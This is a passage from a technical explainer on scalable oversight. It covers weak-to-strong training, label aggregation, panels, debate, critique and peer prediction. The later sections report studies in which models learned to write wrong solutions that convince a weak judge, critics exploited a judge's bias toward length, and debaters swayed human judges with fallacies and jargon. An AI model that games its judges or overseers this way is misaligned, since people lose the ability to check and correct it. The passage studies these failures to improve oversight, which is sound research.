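Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the assumptions about what the student can represent and add a penalty, ε:

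student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

Here the errors and the misfit are averages over the randomness of training. The penalty vanishes if the student's predictions match the average predictions of many possible teachers, given the student that training produced. For squared error, such a student loses the teacher's variance, which is the part of the teacher's error that would change with different training data, but keeps the bias that all those teachers share. This is the same denoising as before, with many possible teachers in place of many contributors.

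How long the student trains also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied artificial images with easy and hard clues to the right label. The teacher could use only the easy clues and guessed when there were none. Some images had both kinds of clue, and the student learned to use the hard clues from these images because the teacher had labeled most of them correctly. With plenty of data, the student's error on new images fell almost to zero while the student still disagreed with many of the teacher's wrong labels. When training continued until the student had fitted every label, its error rose to about the teacher's level.

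On the website, slurs might be an easy sign of hostility for labelers to judge and sarcasm a hard one. Labelers who guess about sarcasm still correctly object to comments that contain both, so a model could learn from those comments what hostile sarcasm looks like. It would not learn this if labelers consistently approved sarcastic comments without slurs.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculated the lowest error a student could reach in a simplified network whose teacher errs only because it is too small. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01, and only if training stops at the right time. If training never stops, the student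 ends up reproducing the teacher.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training too long on weak labels. Without some correct labels, developers can't easily tell when to stop. If they check progress against more of the teacher's labels, a student that has begun to copy the teacher's mistakes can still seem to be improving.

### Learning which labels and supervisors to trust

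A student can also learn from only the more reliable labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to estimate whether a teacher's answer was right from the teacher's internal state as it finished the answer. The network was trained on one multiple-choice test with known answers, then used to select the teacher's answers it rated most likely to be right on five other tests. The teacher was right 43.1% of the time on those five tests. The table shows the average score of a student with 13 billion parameters.

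| What the student learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen answers from the teacher | 74.7% |
| The answers the teacher was most confident in | 75.1% |
| The answers the trust function rated highest | 80.9% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% |

The filter worked much less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also helped little on competition math, where randomly selected labels already worked almost as well as correct ones. Training on randomly selected labels from a teacher that was right on only 4.3% of problems raised a stronger student's score from 18.9% to 26.0%. Trusted labels from the same teacher raised it to 26.6%, and correct labels raised it to 27.4%.

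The most accurate labeler isn't always the best one to train a model on. Suppose one of the website's labelers is right 70% of the time and makes random errors, and another is right 80% of the time but approves every politely worded comment. With enough data, a model trained on the first labeler's choices could approach 100% accuracy, while a model trained on the second's would learn to approve polite abuse and stay near 80%.

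*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a general version of this for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. How well the student does depends on how much of the supervisor's error it inherits. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but one produces a student with an error of 3 and the other a student with an error of 6. The second student does worse because its supervisors' largest errors are of a kind it can represent.

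Li and Cai also show that comparing supervisors can't reveal an error they all share, so finding it takes some correct labels. The number of correct labels needed to weight the supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student model. A small expert-verified sample can therefore help more than many additional weak labels.

### How far weak models resemble people

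Errors in human labels probably affect training differently from a small model's errors. Many labelers make partly different mistakes, which can cancel out, while one small model has a fixed set of mistakes. In this respect, experiments with one weak teacher may understate how much a model could learn from people.

The experiments are probably too optimistic about the mistakes that people share. A large language model is trained on human writing, so it can represent popular misconceptions and predict what people find convincing. It may copy these shared mistakes more readily than the odd failures of a small network. In the mathematical models above, the teacher's errors also come mostly from limited capacity or limited data, while labelers may err because of the guidelines or a lack of time.

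Trust functions are also hard to apply to human labelers, because developers can't read a labeler's internal state. Developers could use stated confidence or time spent on an item instead, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues found in their experiment that the teacher's own confidence was a poor filter.

Researchers usually test weak-to-strong methods on tasks with known answers, because they need those answers to measure the gap. The results are good evidence that a model trained on flawed labels can become more accurate than those labels, but weaker evidence that this will happen on questions where nobody can verify the result.

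### Removing the labelers who disagree

Companies that collect labels often screen for careless workers by checking how often each one agrees with the majority. This catches people who click at random, but it can also remove experts. In the first section's example, a fifth of the comments mislead most labelers. A very large crowd gets all of those comments wrong, so an expert who labels them correctly disagrees with the majority.

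| Labeler | Right answers | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Typical labeler | 70% | 78% |
| Expert, right on 95% of both kinds of comment | 95% | 77% |
| Always gives the popular answer | 80% | 100% |

By this measure, the expert looks slightly worse than a typical labeler. If the website kept only people who agreed with the majority at least 90% of the time, it would lose the expert and keep the last person. The remaining labels would contain less random error, which more data could have averaged out anyway, but almost no correct labels on the misleading comments.

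Careless workers, by comparison, do limited harm. If a tenth of all labels are random clicks, the signal shrinks by a tenth, and collecting about 23% more labels makes up for it. Removing the workers who click at random still saves money, unless it also removes the site's few experts.

Software that cleans datasets can have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues propose a training method that ignores labels contradicting those of similar answers, and it outperformed other methods in their tests. But when most labelers are wrong about a certain kind of answer, the correct labels contradict the others, so the method can ignore them.

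Another common check is to mix in test questions that the company has already answered. This relies on whoever wrote the answers instead of on the majority. If the author is right on 90% of the test questions and an expert on 95%, with independent errors, the expert scores 86%. A labeler who makes exactly the same mistakes as the author scores 100%. Authors can reduce this problem by choosing questions with obvious answers, but then the test measures attention rather than skill. Short tests are also imprecise. With 20 questions, a labeler's score typically misses their true accuracy by about 10 points, so the test can hardly distinguish someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is right 80% of the time.

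Companies can also show people the same item twice, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests. A labeler who is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent gives the same answer twice on only 58% of items. A labeler with fixed opinions repeats every answer, right or wrong, unless a detail such as the order of the answers influences the choice. This check doesn't penalize experts for disagreeing with others, and it helps distinguish random errors from consistent ones. If people often contradict themselves, more labels will help, including several per item. If they are consistent but do badly on a verified sample, the company needs clearer instructions or different labelers.

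## Panels: what combining evaluators restores and what it cannot

On the website in the opening example, a single reviewer is right in 29% of their disagreements with the model. A panel of nine such reviewers, deciding by majority, is right in 62% of its disagreements with the model. The table shows how this share grows with panel size, assuming that all errors, including the model's, are independent.

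| Labelers | Accuracy of the majority | Disagreements with the 85% model that the panel gets right | Average labels per comment if voting stops once the result is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 29% | 1 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 39% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 48% | 3.9 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 55% | 5.4 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 62% | 6.9 |

Replacing the model's answers with those of a panel of seven or more labelers makes the site more accurate but requires many labels. For 1,000 comments, a panel of nine supplies 9,000 labels and leaves 99 errors, compared with 150 for the model alone. Collecting labels on each comment only until five people agree gives the same verdicts with about 6,900 labels.

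*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a more flexible rule, which is to keep buying labels for an item until confidence in the combined answer passes a threshold or the item reaches a maximum number of labels. If all labelers are equally accurate, confidence passes the threshold when one answer leads by a set number of votes. With no maximum, requiring a three-vote lead takes an average of 6.4 labels per comment and gives 92.7% accuracy. This rule is more accurate than the panel of nine and uses fewer labels, because it spends fewer on easy comments and more on close ones.

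Counting the model as a voter saves many more labels. The best weight for an independent voter who is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.73 for the model and 0.85 for a labeler. The model's vote is therefore worth about two labelers' votes, and three labelers can overturn it only if they all disagree with it. The site can start with one labeler and add a second and then a third only if every labeler so far has disagreed with the model. This takes 1.5 labels per comment on average and gives 87.9% accuracy, slightly higher than that of seven labelers without the model.

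### One label on more items, or several on fewer

Overriding the model on a particular comment takes several labels on that comment. If the aim is only to find out which of two models is better, collecting one label each on more comments usually works better. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proved this for yes-or-no tasks with large enough labeling budgets. It also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and smaller budgets, and single labels consistently worked better.

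Errors in the labels shrink the measured gap between the models. With labelers who are right 70% of the time, the measured gap is 0.4 of its true size, and with a majority vote of three such labelers it is 0.57. Tripling the labels on each comment therefore makes the measured gap 1.42 times as large. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many comments instead improves precision by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

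The result changes if items are expensive. By the same arithmetic, when a new item costs as much as a label, three labels per item are about as good as one. When an item costs ten times as much as a label, perhaps because an AI agent has to spend hours on a task, nine to eleven labels per item are best. Dorner and Hardt also assume that, for every item, most labelers would be right, which isn't true of the misleading comments.

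Measuring the spread of opinion also requires several labels per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of models using the patterns of disagreement in five real datasets. They found that for every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), team members Korn and Welty advise adding items to test whether a model matches the majority, and adding raters to test whether it captures the range of views.

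Even ten raters may be too few, because the simulation assumed that raters were drawn anew for each item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for habits that a rater carries from item to item, such as strictness. On one measure, the best number of raters then rose from 9 to 20 for a set of toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations.

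For training, the choice between labeling the same items again and labeling new ones depends on how well the model can pool labels from similar items. Dorner and Hardt cite an experiment in which fine-tuned language models learned more from single labels at realistic error rates. They also cite one in which decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, learned more from repeated labels when errors were frequent. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found in *Quantity vs Quality* that as they increased the share of wrong labels, relabeling images of handwritten digits became more valuable than adding new ones.

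Developers can also choose between cheap labels and good ones. In an example from *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), a good label cost $1 and a weak one 10 cents. It was best to buy only weak labels with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture with $256 to $1,024, and only good labels with more than $1,024. At these prices, a panel of nine weak labelers costs 90 cents per verdict, so it is worth paying for only if that verdict is about as good as a $1 label.

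### How the Dawid–Skene algorithm weighs votes

A majority vote treats a careful labeler and a careless one alike. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, published in 1979, estimates each labeler's error pattern without an answer key. The pattern records how often the person gives each label when a particular answer is right, so it can distinguish someone who flags too much from someone who flags too little. *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out the procedure, which alternates between estimating the error patterns and estimating the answers:

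1. Take a provisional answer for every item. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) recommends the majority vote, because the algorithm struggles if it starts with all answers equally likely.
2. Compare each labeler's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that person's error pattern.
3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how probable each answer is on every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change, then choose the most probable answers.

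Step 3 uses a formula that *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives as

P(answer | labels) ∝ P(answer) × P(label 1 | answer) × P(label 2 | answer) × …

Suppose five people judge 100 comments, and the majority calls 50 of them violations. Measured against the majority, Dana and Eli each flag 92% of the violations and 4% of the acceptable comments. The other three each flag 70% and 30%. On two comments, Dana and Eli see no problem and the other three object, so the majority calls both comments violations. Step 3 compares two explanations for these votes:

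- The comment is a violation: 0.5 × 0.08² × 0.7³ = 0.0011
- The comment is acceptable: 0.5 × 0.96² × 0.3³ = 0.0124

The probability of a violation is 0.0011 / (0.0011 + 0.0124), or about 8%, so the algorithm favors Dana and Eli's label, "acceptable". In the next round, it counts these two comments mostly as acceptable. If nothing else changes, Dana's and Eli's estimated rate of missed violations falls from 8% to 4.5%, and the probability that the comments are violations falls to about 2%.

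In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), the algorithm was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote with panels of three, five or seven labelers. But the labelers in that test were simulated, and their errors were independent, as the algorithm assumes.

On real labels, however, Li (2024) found in *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* that Dawid–Skene did worse than a majority vote on five of seven datasets. It scored 80.1% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the vote scored 91.9%. The other six datasets were quizzes with 20 to 36 questions, which is very little data for estimating anyone's full error pattern. GLAD, a method that estimates only an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question, did better than the vote on four datasets and worse on two.

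Shared errors are a more basic problem. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that Dawid–Skene assumes labelers err independently given the right answer, and that correlated errors can reverse which answer the votes support. If Dana and Eli had learned the job from the same person and both overlooked sarcasm, the algorithm would treat their shared mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

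*SURF* (2020) treats the AI model as one more labeler, so the algorithm learns the model's error pattern along with the other labelers'. But the same warning applies to mistakes the model learned from people.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

In the panels described so far, each member answers the whole question. Perhaps nobody can do that when a question crosses several fields. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) asks each person for only a partial answer. If a patient's illness could come from the heart, lungs, nerves or gut, a cardiologist may be unable to name the cause but able to rule out the heart.

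The method needs multiple-choice questions with K options and a specialist for each option. For every question, it picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no gives only a *complementary label*, an option known to be wrong.

Let q be the share of questions with complementary labels on which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that is right always avoids it. A model that is wrong has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so the model avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). If A is the model's accuracy, then

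q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If the model avoids the ruled-out option on 95% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

Complementary labels carry less information than correct answers, so the method needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many of them for the same precision. That is about 3.4 times as many for this model, but 71 times for a model that answers 20% of 16-option questions correctly.

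Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, the estimate of GPT-5-nano's accuracy was 90.6% using complementary labels alone and 91.9% when they were combined with some correct answers, compared with 92.7% from the full answer key. The method worked poorly when a model assigned 496 Japanese financial reports to 16 industries. It estimated the model's accuracy at 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. With 3,269 reports, the standard error fell to about 6 points.

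Complementary labels also guided an automatic search for better ways of organizing AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, math problems and the classification of medical abstracts, so these labels can help improve a system as well as audit it.

Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from the answer keys instead of collecting them from specialists, so the labels contained no mistakes. Real specialists would make some, and the formula magnifies their errors. If four answers are equally common and specialists wrongly rule out the right one in 5% of the cases in their field, the estimate for a model that is 85% accurate falls to 81%. The method also fails if the right answer isn't among the options. But it requires people to judge only what they know best, where they are most likely to be more accurate than the model.

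### When a weaker judge improves a stronger one

As the section on single outputs showed, a less accurate reviewer can help by deciding the comments on which the model is unsure. Overseers can also use the reviewer's confidence, if the reviewer and the model make different mistakes. Suppose a reviewer feels sure about a third of comments and is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If the model is right on 85% of both groups, letting the reviewer decide only the comments they feel sure about raises accuracy from 85% to 86.7%. This method would not help if the reviewer felt equally sure about every comment.

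Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, turned this into a formula for choosing between two options:

log-odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H x_H + β_M x_M

Here x_H is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second, and x_M is the same for the model. Logistic regression fits the weights β to questions with known answers. A judge gets a larger weight if they are accurate and their confidence is a good guide to when they are right.

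Yáñez and colleagues tested teams of people and models on a task in which 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models saw two versions of a study's summary and had to pick the one with the real results. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, but adding a person improved all seven possible combinations of one, two or three models. The researchers had chosen questions and models for which the gap in accuracy was small, because a person can add little to a much more accurate model.

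*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used an AI fact-checker's confidence to divide up the work of checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker researched each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority of about five or six people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people.

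Having people rate those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with about 1,500 human ratings instead of 10,500. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same sentences. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. Even this help stopped improving their accuracy as they gained practice.

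In a broader test, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including deceptive chatbot answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Panels of three people were less accurate than a Claude Sonnet model, at 62.5% against 65.3%. The panel was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

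Rules for choosing between human and model answers gained nothing on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure. Even with the best-performing rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Sonnet's stated confidence was only moderately informative. In a pair of its answers, one right and one wrong, its confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time. People and models made different mistakes, but neither's confidence identified those mistakes well enough for the rules to help.

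### Labelers who consult a model

Help from a model can also remove the differences that make people useful. When Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, the share of Sonnet's errors that panels corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini helped with parts of the task, the share of its errors that panels corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the panels did better where the model was right. The comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

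*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labeled subjective material, some with a model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them feel more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Evaluating models against the assisted labels inflated their scores. On some labels, a model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms, rose by as much as 0.56.

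Labelers also consult models on their own initiative. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. In earlier studies they cite, an estimated 30% to 40% of workers did this. These figures are for written answers, and people who only click a label may have less reason to ask a model.

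To detect AI-assisted answers, researchers mostly look for a machine-like style or suspiciously fast work, but Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell assisted answers from unassisted ones. Nine of the 155 people who answered the survey admitted to using AI for parts of it.

A panel's accuracy may not reveal the problem either. Suppose three of the website's nine labelers secretly copy the model they are supposed to check. The panel is still right 90.4% of the time, slightly more than before. But it now corrects only 42% of the model's errors instead of 90%, because at least five of the six honest labelers have to be right to form a majority against the model. If five labelers copy the model, the panel always agrees with it.

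### Talking before voting

Discussion can help a panel whose members know different things, like the lawyer and the cryptographer in an earlier section. It can also help when only a minority of the panel is right. Only 30% of labelers judge the website's misleading comments correctly, so a majority vote of nine is right about 10% of the time, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the nine is right. If that person can show the others why, for instance by pointing out a coded insult, discussion could turn most of these errors into correct verdicts.

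A panel can be much less accurate if its members copy each other. Suppose one of the nine speaks first, and each of the others adopts that answer half the time and otherwise judges independently. The majority's accuracy then falls from 90.1% to 73%, hardly better than one person's.

There is little evidence from oversight itself on whether discussion helps. The randomized trials that Good Judgment cites, in which teams of forecasters beat individuals, suggest that it does. So does the success of Metaculus' professional forecasters, though nobody tested the same professionals without discussion. But people readily adopted a model's suggestions in the labeling experiments above, and a confident colleague might influence them in the same way. In the breast-screening study, a second reading by a pair didn't always preserve a correct warning.

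A panel can get some of the benefits of both independent voting and discussion by voting privately, discussing only the items on which it is split, and voting again. The first votes remain independent, so an algorithm such as Dawid–Skene can still use them. This procedure doesn't correct mistakes that every member makes, because the panel agrees on those items and so never discusses them.

### When no panel is large enough

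In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, shared errors removed much of the accuracy that panels could have gained. Individual fact-checkers were right 75.1% of the time. Five independent people of that accuracy would have reached about 90% by majority vote, beating the AI's 87.7%. The actual panels reached 80.6%, less than three independent people would have. As the first section showed, if errors are correlated enough, adding more labelers will not close the gap with the AI.

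A large panel can also outvote an expert. In Li's quiz on medicines, one of the 45 workers answered 33 of the 36 questions correctly, or 91.7%. The typical worker scored 41.7% and the majority vote 66.7%. Dawid–Skene reached only 69.4%. The organizers could have found the expert with a short test of questions with verified answers, then used that person's answers instead of the panel's.

Giving a model the same vote as everyone else wastes its accuracy in the same way. ChatGPT alone scored 95.8% on Li's quiz about Chinese vocabulary. When its answers counted as one vote alongside those of 50 workers, the majority scored 62.5%, the same as without ChatGPT.

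A given panel also stops outperforming models as they improve. If the errors of the website's labelers are independent, it takes nine of them to outperform a model that is 90% accurate, 17 for a 95% model and 31 for a 99% model. Three specialists who are each right 90% of the time would outperform the 95% model, so they would be cheaper than the 17 labelers even at five times the price per label.

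Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which people could still contribute. They considered more than 40 sets of test questions and kept eight. A common reason for rejecting the others was that models already answered nearly every question correctly. Panels could correct the model on 12.7% of items, but this figure probably overstates how often they could do so elsewhere, because the models used for screening scored below 70% on all eight sets.

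## Oversight that does not need a judge better than the model

Some checks on a model don't require anyone to know a better answer, so overseers can use them even when the model is more accurate than any person or panel they can find. The table lists four such checks and what each depends on.

| Approach | What it needs instead of a better judge |
|---|---|
| Critique and debate | People who can judge a specific objection, which is easier than the task itself |
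| Peer prediction | Several models that mostly answer honestly, and a weak model that predicts their answers |
| Internal Coherence Maximization | A model that already has the concept people want it to apply |
| External checks | An outcome, a test or a proof that shows whether the answer is right |

### Judging an objection instead of an answer

In critique, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's answer, and a person decides whether those flaws are real. This relies on a specific flaw being easier to check than the whole answer. For example, many people who couldn't check a 40-step proof could check a claim that step 17 divides by zero.

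Suppose a critic model reviews the website's labels. It objects to 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones, each time for a specific reason, such as that a phrase is a known coded insult. The reviewer rejects a label only if the objection seems valid, and judges objections correctly 90% of the time. The reviewer therefore rejects 72% of the wrong labels and 1% of the right ones. These verdicts are right 95% of the time, although the reviewer alone would judge only 70% of the comments correctly. If the critic makes many of the same mistakes as the model and objects to only 30% of the wrong labels, the verdicts are right 88% of the time, little better than accepting every label.

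In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winning model. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honest arguments win more often and training makes the models more honest.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. Judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.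 In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges in this setting. The same year, however, Kenton and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently help judges who could already see all the information. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't read.

Early results for critiques were more consistent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study, by Saunders and colleagues, also found that larger models' answers were harder to criticize, but that the larger models were better critics.

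### Debates in front of human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. Each participant chose between two statements, one of them true, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The researchers also combined small groups' answers into votes.

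| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single judges' improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but it was a rise from 38 to 53 correct out of only 92 people. With so few people, their final accuracy is not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing or the consultancy group's 48.8%. The debate group also happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group.

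The votes did better, which suggests that people who read the same debate still make partly different mistakes. Discussing the debate for three to ten minutes didn't make groups more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Confident judges were right more often, though. Across the debate and discussion groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, but those at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time. Overseers could therefore accept the confident verdicts and have the others checked more closely.

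Debate may also help people judge claims on topics where they already hold strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with different beliefs about COVID-19 and found that debate improved accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

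Persuasive tricks can also help a debater win, whether or not it is right. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, one side used logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length, or tried to anchor the judge to an early impression. Among 369 human judges, these tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

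This probably overstates the effect of a randomly chosen trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But a developer who trains debaters to win also selects for whatever sways the judge. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out, but an experiment that manipulates only one side can't test this.

### Judges who already know the model's answer

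A judge can read a debate without knowing which side the model would have chosen by itself, but in practice judges often see the model's answer first or can guess it. *Confirmation bias*, published in July 2025, tested what happens when people know the model's answer and know that the model is usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to a model. If they had always accepted the model's answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

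Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But in an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, they did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. Reading both sides may therefore help most when the model is wrong, which is when oversight matters most, even if it barely changes average accuracy.

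The second experiment gave 106 people much more time. For each of 48 questions, they read the model's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, despite a $15 bonus for each right answer. They may have found support for some claim in an answer and taken it as support for the conclusion.

The 106 people who saw the model's answers were right about 74% of the time, no better than the model. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the model had written to help people check its answers, but the list didn't improve their accuracy. Ten other people did the same research without help from the model and were right 73% of the time on average. Two of those ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers. The group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answers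 did harm, but showing them first meant that the overseers had no independent opinion to use for triage.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyzed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a model did better than the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn what people know.

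### Weaker models as judges

Developers also use AI models as judges, because collecting human verdicts is slow and expensive. Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer is right. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged, could solve 62.5%. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points compared with hearing only from the model that had proposed the answer. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.)

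Critics helped in three of the five pairs of models, mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the other two pairs, the judge verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarized what the critic had said. The critic's first statement produced almost all of the improvement, so later rebuttals may not be worth running when the aim is only to label answers.

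In Carro and colleagues' tests on science and technology questions, debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Discussion among AI judges sometimes favored wrong answers. In panels of seven copies of Sonnet, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and backgrounds, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

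In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model that solved math problems and, in a second role, criticized its own solutions. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether each solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favor of the solution, and the critic's reward was the share against it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
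|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. More importantly, it kept the solver's accuracy near its peak for much longer. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that convinced the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it near the peak is much safer.

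The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it learned to write ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit can keep a critic from explaining a real flaw properly. They think that without a restriction of this kind, training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

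### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

*Peer prediction* rewards honest answers without requiring anyone to judge whether they are right. Economists developed it for groups of people whose answers nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, January 2026) adapted it to language models.

Several models answer the same question, and a weak model, the predictor, estimates how likely each of their answers is. The score of answer A depends on how much reading it improves the predictor's estimate of each other answer B:

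score of A = sum over the other answers B of [ln P(B | A) − ln P(B)]

P(B) is the probability the predictor assigns to B before it reads A, and P(B | A) is the probability afterwards. An answer that helps the predictor predict the other answers gets a positive score, an uninformative one gets about zero, and a misleading one gets a negative score. If there are several predictors, the scores from each are added. The published rule also pairs each answer with itself, which the following example leaves out.

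Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question. Before it is given any answers, the predictor assigns a 50% chance each to yes and no. Given one model's answer, it assigns an 80% chance that another model answered the same way. Two matching answers then score ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 each, and two conflicting answers score ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 each.

| Model | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.47 − 0.92 = −0.45 |
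| B | Yes | 0.47 − 0.92 = −0.45 |
| C | No | −0.92 − 0.92 = −1.83 |

If the right answer is yes and C is lying, the scores correctly put C last, even though the predictor had no access to the right answer.

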